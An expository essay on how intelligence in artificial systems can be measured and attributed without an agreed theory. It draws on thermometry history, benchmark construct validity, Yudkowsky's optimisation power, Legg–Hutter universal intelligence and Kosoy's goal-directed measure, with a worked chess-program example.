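# Measuring and attributing intelligence to artificial systems without a theory of intelligence

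## What it means to measure intelligence without a theory of it

Researchers measure the intelligence of artificial systems by setting them tasks, such as puzzles, examination questions, games and professional work, and scoring the results. The scores usually serve to rank the systems. People also cite them to argue that a machine is intelligent, or that its intelligence comes from a particular part or from the way it was trained. All of these claims presuppose some idea of what intelligence is, but neither psychology nor computer science has a widely accepted theory of what it consists of and how it produces the behaviour that tests record.

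### The dispute over definitions

In 1986 the psychologists Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence and got two dozen different answers, according to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024). The computer scientists Legg and Hutter began *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and in a separate survey they collected about seventy definitions.

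The disagreement is less complete than these counts suggest. Fifty-two professors signed an editorial that described intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples rather than a concept that covers them. The objection matters more for machines than for people, because a machine may be excellent at one of these abilities and very poor at another, and the list includes no rule for weighing them.

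Definitions of intelligence written with machines in mind differ in substance. Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turn into a formula. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Gignac and Szodorai define it as the most a system can do when its goal is new to it. A system with a thousand built-in skills that never learned another could do well by Legg and Hutter's definition and very badly by Chollet's.

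One way around the dispute is to let the tests define intelligence, as the psychologist Boring proposed in 1923 in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition, though readers often take it for a joke or an admission of defeat. He started from the observation that when a large group of people takes two different intelligence tests, the differences between individuals are roughly the same on both.

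Operationalism, a stricter version of this idea, makes the definition permanent. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so length measured with a ruler and length measured with a light pulse are strictly two different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists several problems with this view, including that it makes every measuring operation reliable by definition. If it were applied to intelligence, each test would measure a different intelligence, and nobody could ask whether a test measures the right thing, a question that Boring's provisional definition leaves open.

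### Measurement before theory: the case of temperature

Physicists had useful thermometers long before they had a sound theory of temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how they managed this in a 2004 book, and Granados Mateo retells his argument in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026).

People first judged temperature by bodily sensation. They trusted the first thermoscopes, which had a fluid that expanded as it warmed but no numerical scale, because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. Later, they used thermoscopes to correct sensation. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water feels two temperatures, but a thermoscope shows only one. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: each standard builds on an earlier one, keeping most of its results and correcting some. The lecture notes in NYU's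 *Inventing Temperature* trace the process from sensation to the numerical thermometer.

Thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on their instruments. Early candidates included melting butter, deep cellars and the heat of blood. Boiling water looked better, but in the 1770s even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they put its boiling point. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling. The steam from boiling water, at a stated pressure, turned out to be the more reliable standard, which illustrates Chang's point that fixed points nature does not supply "must be manufactured".

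Two fixed points do not determine the scale between them. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to Chang's figures, cited in the NYU notes. Observers cannot see temperature (X) directly, so they infer it from the height of the fluid (Y) by a law X = f(Y). Checking the form of f would require independent values of X, but only a thermometer can supply values of X.

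In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, whatever the true temperature was. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354.0. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees, so Regnault adopted air. The great merit of his test was that it needed hardly any theory of heat, but it could not have chosen between two types of thermometer that each passed while disagreeing with the other.

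The theory came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines. He revised the scale after James Joule's work on energy. The Joule–Thomson experiments then connected this abstract scale to gas thermometers, so physicists could use the theory to correct their instruments. Physicists therefore trusted thermometers first because their readings agreed, and later because of a theory that this agreement had helped them build.

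### Where the comparison fails

Part of this applies to people. According to Legg and Hutter, standard intelligence tests, properly applied, all measure approximately the same thing, and a person's result is stable over time and predicts academic performance. The agreement among tests resembles the agreement among instruments that Regnault wanted. *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016) explicitly draws the parallel between temperature and psychological measurement.

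Intelligence has no fixed points like those used to calibrate thermometers. Human tests have at least a rough outside check, since a low score for a groundbreaking physicist would discredit the test. Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that no such check exists for an octopus or a bee, and that it is hard to show that an animal test measures more than the ability to do that test. Human performance is a poor fixed point for machines because, while steam is equally hot for every thermometer, long multiplication is much harder for a person than for a computer. Some human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for machines, and Gamez adds that programmers could easily write software that beats people on IQ tests. Giving a human test to a machine means using it outside the range for which it was calibrated.

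Agreement among machine tests is also harder to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed with those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they did with one another. In a subset of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Regnault could vary the glass in his thermometers and hold the rest constant, but benchmarks differ in many ways at once, and two of them may agree because their makers built them alike.

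The reasoning and knowledge result can be read more generously. In people, the main evidence for a general intelligence, which Boring called the "common factor", is that scores on different mental tests correlate. The models may have a common factor too, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove one. If so, the correlation would count against a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning in particular, but in favour of one presented as a test of general ability.

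Finally, Regnault assumed that a body has one temperature at a time. Intelligence may not have a single value in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses concepts, such as poverty, that have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing meaning, and intelligence could well be another.

### Construct validity

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that people infer from patterns in behaviour because they cannot observe it directly.

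BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias in language models, shows how validity can fail. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives too little information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the rank correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 stronger than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer who reports a better BBQ accuracy as a reduction in bias may therefore be reporting better reasoning. The researchers stress that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so the ones they used for comparison could also be faulty. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than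 half rested on a contested definition of the concept being measured or on none.

Specialists disagree about what it takes to establish validity. Freiesleben (2026) compares the main accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. In the oldest, by Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations (for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory), and a test is valid if its scores show those relations. For Messick and Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Borsboom's account is stricter, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

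Freiesleben prefers the first account for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute rather than to behave in the patterns people associate with it, and research on the inner workings of models has so far explained mainly narrow behaviours such as addition. He acknowledges that the best-developed network comes from human psychology and that its relations may not hold in a machine. The choice between these accounts also affects what counts as evidence. If Borsboom is right, a tester has to consider what happens inside the system, whereas on Cronbach and Meehl's account a rich enough pattern of scores may be enough.

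### A chess program, and the questions it raises

People have to think hard to play chess well, so it once looked like a good test of intelligence. But Legg and Hutter note that a machine can play it largely by brute-force search. A simple chess program is therefore a convenient example.

Suppose the program has three parts. Its opening book stores first moves copied from the games of strong players. Its evaluation function takes a position and returns a number, for instance +1 when White is a pawn ahead. Its search tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to a set depth, then rates the final positions with the evaluation function. It chooses the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent also plays well. The program looks in the book first and searches only when the position is not there.

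Suppose the program solves 60 of 100 published chess puzzles. Its makers then add the 100 solutions to the book, and it solves all 100, but it still solves only 60 of 100 new puzzles of the same difficulty. The 40-point gain is achievement, which is skill gained by training on the test, and it is no evidence of how the program handles new positions. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, a stored ability to solve problems, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new ones.

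Gignac and Szodorai reserve the word "intelligence" for success at novel tasks, and they concluded that the evidence from the systems of early 2024 supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. That conclusion depends on their definition. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require goals to be new, so a large book gets credit for whatever success it brings. Chollet disagrees, arguing that developers can produce skill with stored knowledge and practice. The novelty requirement is also hard to apply, because a puzzle is new only relative to what a system has already encountered, and the system's answers alone may not reveal what that was.

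We can ask how intelligent the program is as a whole and which part of it deserves the credit for its play. We can also ask whether the credit belongs to the program or to the process that made it, including the programmers and the players whose games fill the book.

A system is whatever receives one score, so the program with its book and the program without it are different systems, as are a language model alone and the same model with a calculator. Testers can use two kinds of evidence about a system. Behavioural evidence consists only of what the system does in response to inputs, such as games won or puzzles solved. Structural evidence concerns how the system produces that behaviour, which a tester can learn by reading the code or logging whether each move came from the book or from the search. Behaviour on fresh puzzles was enough to reveal the stored solutions, and a log would have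 revealed them on the original set. Philosophers disagree about whether structure could still matter if two systems behaved identically on every possible input, as a program and a complete lookup table of its answers would.

The second and third questions divide the system in different ways. One divides it into components that exist alongside each other, such as the book, the evaluation function and the search. The other divides it into phases of its history or operation, such as design, training, or computation at the time of use. A component can depend on more than one phase. Programmers may have chosen the form of the evaluation function during design, and a training run may have set its numbers. The search runs during the game but follows a rule that dates from design. Half the credit for the search and half for training would therefore not add up to the whole, because the two shares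 belong to different divisions.

Some components are also easier to separate than others. A module is a part that does a specific job and depends little on the rest of the system, and modularity is the degree to which a system divides into such parts. The opening book comes close to a pure module, because the program can still play without it, only worse in the first moves. The search and the evaluation function depend on each other much more. Without an evaluation function, the search can recognise only finished games, which lie far beyond its depth from most positions. The evaluation function can do little without the search beyond rating the positions one move away.

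## Scoring a system by the goals it reaches

To find out how much the opening book or the search contributes to a chess program, a tester first needs a score for the whole program. Scoring is easiest when the tester already knows the goal. A chess program has to win, so the tester can count wins or solved puzzles without the harder task of inferring the program's goal from its behaviour. But nobody can compare 60 solved puzzles with the minutes a delivery robot saves on its round, so several theorists have tried to put all goal-seeking systems on one scale.

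### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), started from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers events towards outcomes it prefers. He measures how small a target it hits. The tester needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and a way to measure the size of any set of outcomes, which in a finite case just means counting them. Optimisation power, in bits, is then

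−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of all outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and only 4, including the one the system reached, are at least as good as that one. The share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the optimisation power is 8 bits. If the system had reached the best outcome, it would have scored 10 bits. An outcome exactly halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit, and the worst outcome scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

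The calculation uses only the ranking of outcomes, so a tester can compare a system whose goal is to win at chess with one whose goal is to lose. But it ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and how much the system does to secure it. One commenter on the post imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a particular coin from landing heads. It would score about one bit, even if it vaporised the coin and then built an enormous apparatus to make sure the coin was gone.

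Bits also add up across independent tasks. Another commenter considered a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, scoring 3 bits each time. If it solves the puzzle twice, there are 64 joint outcomes and it scores 6 bits. The commenter found it odd that running a machine more often should make it more powerful. He suggested using the total to measure the optimisation exerted on a given occasion, and defining a system's power as the average over the outcomes it tends to produce. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck, since in the example of 1,024 outcomes a blind draw would score 8 bits or more about once in 256 tries.

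The figure depends heavily on which outcomes the tester counts as possible. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves, only one of which wins. A program that finds it scores 5 bits. If the tester instead counts every pair of a starting square and a destination square, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possibilities, and the same move scores 12 bits. Yudkowsky describes the baseline as the probability each outcome would have if no optimiser were at work, but it is unclear what that means for a chess move. He observes that people use a different baseline in practice: solutions that come to them easily seem probable, so they give a machine little credit for finding them. He thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress.

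He also holds that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter objected that this repeats the mistake behind p-values, because it relies only on how unlikely the result would be by chance. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

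### What Yudkowsky wanted from a definition

In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a definition of intelligence should separate form from function. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, does not do this. In his analogy, anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this does not help someone build an aeroplane. He also wanted the definition to give a quantity rather than a yes or no, and not to be modelled on human abilities.

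He ranks outcomes to meet two other criteria. He wanted to compare systems with different goals. Average utility, which measures how much a system values the outcomes it gets, is unsuitable for this because adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, changes the average without changing the system's preferences. He also wanted to recognise intelligence by observation, without first assuming that the thing observed has a fixed goal, or any goal at all.

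Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence to give a very high score to an entity that can develop nanotechnology, but not to one that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. He also didn't want the definition to confine intelligence to a narrow domain. Outside the rules of chess, a player could lift the opponent's queen off the board, and he wanted a definition to count such shortcuts as creative.

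Yudkowsky would also have liked an operational test, but that conflicts with these demands. He gave it up, accepting that researchers can only approximate optimisation power for real-world problems. He had an exact definition and no procedure, the reverse of Regnault's position with his thermometers.

### The dispute over resources

Counting only bits of optimisation power could make natural selection look as intelligent as human engineers. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, because engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments as natural selection had would produce far better designs. He defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

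The economist Robin Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He proposed a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. For the chess program, the output might be the number of puzzles solved, and the inputs might be the seconds of search per move and the number of positions in the book. An economist can then ask how many more puzzles the program solves with one more second of search and the same book. The gain may be large at one second and almost nothing at a hundred, and you can't see that difference from a single ratio.

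Yudkowsky agreed that his ratio of bits to operations was naive. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspected that the second mind had the better design. A comparison with random guessing supports him. Random guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind does barely better than guessing. An 80-bit target would take about 10²⁴ random guesses, but the second mind needs only 2 × 10¹² operations.

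He also had doubts about production functions. Economists usually need prices to put different inputs and outputs in common units, and he complained that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Information is especially hard to price by quantity, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. An observer who sees a mind give up memory to gain processing time cannot tell whether it made a good trade or uses memory badly.

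Yudkowsky eventually conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. Suppose program A solves 50 puzzles at one second per move and 60 at ten seconds, while program B solves 40 at one second and 75 at ten. Neither is better overall, because the ranking depends on the time allowed. Hanson's production function describes this case well, as two curves that cross, but it doesn't produce a single number either. Hanson was right that a ratio of output to inputs discards useful information, and Yudkowsky was right that a production function still leaves open what to count as output and how to value the inputs.

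Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. If limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, mentioning it adds nothing. If it is not, it would be strange to call an immensely capable machine unintelligent because it uses a great deal of computation. Similarly, nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the intelligence a system achieves per unit of computation, as a separate and important quantity.

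### Ten million bits from a few lines of code

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby raised a more damaging objection, that an easier task can score more bits than a harder one. Suppose a program must output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program that succeeds has an optimisation power of 9,999,999 bits. Now suppose the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, but this task seems much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

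Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the short program and overlook the work of inventing it. A mind that missed the pattern but found it easy to sing MP3s would disagree. The first task really would be harder for someone who submitted random strings to a tester and could not see how the tester judged them. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a complicated human notion, which theorists should define in terms of optimisation power rather than the reverse. He added that it is more natural to describe performance as optimisation when it covers many problems, because the goal of a single problem may take at least as long to state as the output.

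The reply holds if the tester answers only yes or no, but another commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that it fails if the tester gives answers graded from bad to good. Suppose the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs differ. A program can start with any string, flip every bit from a chosen place to the end, and keep the change if the count falls. Each change affects only one pair, so the program finishes in at most 9,999,999 attempts, whereas random guessing would take about 2 to the power of 9,999,999. No similarly simple procedure is known for making a pleasant song.

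Yudkowsky's answer therefore defends optimisation power as a measure of how rare a result is. It does not show that rarity measures the intelligence needed to get the result. The intelligence needed also depends on how the good outcomes are arranged among the bad ones. A commenter made the same point with a program that always steps uphill. It finds the top of a single hill but can get stuck on a lower peak in a mountain range, even if the highest points are equally rare in both landscapes.

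Yudkowsky handles such differences by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. This would correctly count the ten million equal bits as an easy task. It also requires a measure over algorithms, and program length is an obvious candidate.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter weight the tasks by program length. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, so the tester sets the goal by deciding what the environment rewards. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one, which wins half the time. A more capable agent also keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

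The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all μ in E.

Here π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π earns in μ, averaged over chance outcomes. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Σ means that the terms are added up, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

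The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite sum. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An environment can be very complex in this sense and still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

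An invented example with three environments shows how the weights work. The learner is a simple program that finds out which actions earn reward, and the chess program can only play chess. The last two columns give the weights on two reference machines.

| Environment | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 0.6 | 0 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 |
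| Press whichever button is lit | 0.4 | 0 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 |
| Play chess | 0 | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the chess program scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, below a basic agent that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

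Nobody can compute Υ exactly. It is an infinite sum, and no program can work out K for every environment, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which shorter candidates never finish running. Practical tests therefore use a sample of environments and a substitute for K. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test, and compare the case with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they instead used a fixed set of tests as the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that the definition gives a single quantity to approximate, which it may not, because Υ depends on the choice of reference machine.

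### The choice of reference machine

Chess is almost a built-in instruction on machine B in the table, so describing it takes one bit. The learner now scores 0.025 and the chess program 0.5, which reverses their order although neither program has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could depend on the reference machine, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They had some mathematical reason for optimism, because any universal computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits. That change matters little for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but the formula for Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so reducing the complexity of chess from ten bits to one multiplies its weight by 512.

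Hutter himself later showed, with Leike, how serious the problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how the scores change under different "universal priors", sets of weights that give every environment in the class some positive share. For any deterministic agent, we can define an environment that never gives any reward to agents that begin with the same action, and gives full reward for ever to agents that begin with any other. Suppose this environment gets a weight of 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is divided among all environments in the usual way. The original agent then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

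The construction works even against AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter regard as perfect. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Conversely, Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some universal prior gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

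AIXI itself can perform badly if its designers give it bad weights. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI assigns a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as AIXI expects even a little reward from following the policy, it never departs from it, and so never learns that the prediction was false. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a policy has maximal intelligence exactly when it is optimal for the weights used in the score. In effect, an agent scores well by sharing the tester's assumptions about which worlds are likely.

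One defence is that these weights come from contrived machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their main constructions are unnatural. But nobody has defined what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from the machines themselves, by giving more weight to those that others can simulate with short programs, but found that the procedure never converges. Testers could instead require the reference machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but they would then have to choose the standard.

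A bad machine can also be fairly close to an ordinary one. With a dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI following a favoured policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, simulating the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes only about ten extra bits. Simulating the rigged machine on the ordinary one requires a description of the favoured policy, so a limit on the length of this translation would exclude complex policies more readily than simple ones such as doing nothing. Legg and Hutter's hope that reasonable machines will mostly agree may still be correct. Until someone shows this, a universal intelligence score means little without its reference machine, and a ranking deserves more trust if it also holds on several other machines.

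A low score does not necessarily mean that an agent lacks skill. Legg and Hutter expected an agent that acts at random to score low. In later work, Legg and Joel Veness used symmetric weights, under which a random agent scores 1/2. An agent near the bottom of that scale is capable, because consistently avoiding reward takes as much skill as collecting it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

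David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems state, roughly, that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program has seen the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. Two five-bit sequences begin this way, 01010 and 01011. If they count equally, a program that continues the pattern does no better than one that always expects patterns to break.

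Legg and Hutter report that some critics have inferred from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. They answer that the theorems do not apply because their definition gives simple environments more weight, so an agent that exploits simple patterns has an advantage. They acknowledge that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can do by their definition, though in 2007 they knew of none.

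Their answer is correct, but it shows where the assumptions enter. Ranking agents by general ability requires deciding which environments matter more, and in universal intelligence the reference machine determines this. Leike and Hutter proved a related result that involves no averaging. Under the test they considered, an agent is good if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy passes, because for any policy there is a computable environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival, so the test cannot separate good agents from bad ones.

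The theorems are compatible with general ability in the real world. That world is full of regularities, and a method that exploits them can do better than others over a very wide range of problems. It would do worse in worlds without those regularities, but that matters little to anyone who will never encounter such worlds.

### Scoring prediction instead of reward

Gamez argues that reward is the wrong thing to measure. People find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, but success at these has little to do with intelligence. Intelligent people also often choose hard goals and so get less reward. In a computer, "reward" is only a label for a variable, and a system might increase the variable without achieving anything. He also imagines a strong agent and a weak one that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres. Only the strong one can carry out the plan and get the reward,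 although the two are equally intelligent.

Only some of these objections count against universal intelligence. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework cannot choose easy goals or reward itself, because the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that the framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own reward. The rock is a better objection, and it also applies to optimisation power. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account and can then bring about far more than Einstein. A tester can answer both cases by stating what counts as part of the system. If the muscles or the money count, they contribute to the score, and it no longer measures only the mind.

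Gamez proposes to measure how well a system predicts its own future internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. He compares the system's predictions with what then happens, using the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that P and Q give to the i-th possible value. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The score for one prediction is 1 − H. Suppose an agent predicts a wall ahead with probability 0.7 and an empty square with probability 0.3, and in that situation there is always a wall. H is about 0.40, so the agent scores 0.60.

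Gamez then adds up the scores over all the agent's internal states, all the times it predicts, and all the situations it can tell apart. Simple environments are easier to predict, so he multiplies the sum by the predictions' compressed length divided by their original length. When he combines several environments, he applies another factor to stop an agent from doubling its score by repeating itself. This factor is close to 1 if the environments are very different and about 1/2 for two that are nearly the same. He calls the total "crystallised intelligence" and its rate of change "fluid intelligence".

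Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in a maze. The agent could sense the square under it and the squares in front and to either side, and could turn or jump forward. It used past experience to predict what it would sense after each action, and treated all possibilities as equally likely when it had none. Gamez first switched off the agent's learning and ran it through every possible movement in every location to establish the true probabilities. He then switched learning on and calculated both kinds of intelligence as the agent explored. The experiment shows that the measure can be calculated for a small system, which is an advantage over Υ, but it does not test whether the result corresponds to intelligence in any other sense.

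An agent that gives equal odds to a wall and an empty square still scores 0.46 when there is always a wall, so Gamez suggests subtracting a random guesser's score. A system could also get a high score in every environment by creating many internal counters that go up by one at every step and predicting them perfectly. To address this, he proposes giving less weight to states with little connection to the outside world. The score also doesn't measure how well a system chooses its actions. A chess program that predicted every position perfectly and always chose to lose would get the maximum score. That may be acceptable if its goal was to lose, but it would get the same score if it was trying to win.

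### One score for the whole policy

Optimisation power depends on the outcome a system reaches, and universal intelligence on its policy. Two chess programs that play the same move in every position therefore receive the same score, even if one looks up each move in a huge book and the other finds it by search. Legg and Hutter openly accept this because they care about how well a system works. They would give full credit to an absurdly large table of stored answers if it succeeded in a wide range of environments.

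Leike and Hutter show that such a table could come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the rewards after the first 90 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the total. A table that copies a policy for those 90 steps will score within 0.01 of it, whatever the table does afterwards.

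Gamez's measure is a partial exception, because the tester has to look inside the system and decide which of its states are predictions. In a computer, these might be the variables its programmers named or the contents of its memory chips, and the choice can change the score. The result is still a total for the whole agent.

The owner of a chess program cannot learn from any of these scores whether it wins because of its opening book, its evaluation function or its search. The scores also don't separate what the machine does during a game from what its programmers did beforehand. Yudkowsky noticed this distinction in Deep Blue, which its programmers built in a single effort but which had to optimise every game afresh. The owner could remove the book and score the program again, but would need a further argument to treat the difference between the two scores as the book's share of the credit.

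## Working out what a system's goal is

The scores in the last section take a goal as given, either a reward or a ranking of outcomes. That works for a chess program that someone bought to win games. But suppose a tester finds an unlabelled program that loses every game. It may be a hopeless player, or an excellent player of a variant in which the side that gives checkmate loses. The program gets the lowest possible score if the tester counts wins and the highest if the tester counts losses.

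### Goals that fit any behaviour

It is difficult to infer a system's goal from its behavior because some goal will fit whatever the system does. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an observer can give any policy a utility function that rewards exactly that policy.

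A contrived goal can make even a rock look optimal. If the goal assigns 1 to every course of events in which the rock does nothing and 0 to all others, the rock always gets the highest possible score. If the rock could have ended up in any of 1,024 places and the observer ranks its actual place first, its optimisation power is 10 bits, the maximum. Contrived beliefs have the same effect. Doing nothing is the best policy for any system that is nearly certain that every movement leads to disaster, much like AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

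Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued from cases like these that nobody can work out a system's utility function from its behaviour alone. An observer would also need an assumption about how the system's goals relate to its actions. Kosoy disagrees and thinks comparing complexities is enough.

### Kosoy's measure

Allowing only simple goals and simple beliefs does not clearly separate simple goals from contrived ones, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Kosoy instead compares the length of a goal's description with the length of a description of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, the rules of chess and the aim of winning can be described much more briefly than how to play well.

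In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here C is complexity in bits. The prior ζ gives the probabilities of different environments, and a policy does as well as π if its expected utility under ζ is at least as high as π's. ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and D measures how far ζ departs from it, so strange beliefs are penalised in bits, as strange goals are.

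Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the goal of winning at chess, the prior is the standard one (so D is 0), and the simplest policy that wins as often as our program takes 1,200 bits. Then g is 200. If we replace this goal with one copied from the program's behaviour, "play exactly the moves this program plays", stating the goal requires a description of the program's play, so C(U) also rises to about 1,200. The program is itself one of the policies that do as well as the program, so the inequality must hold for it, giving 1,200 ≥ 0 + 1,200 + g. For the copied goal, g is therefore about zero. For the rock, g can't be much above zero under any goal, because g can never exceed the complexity of the policy, and doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe.

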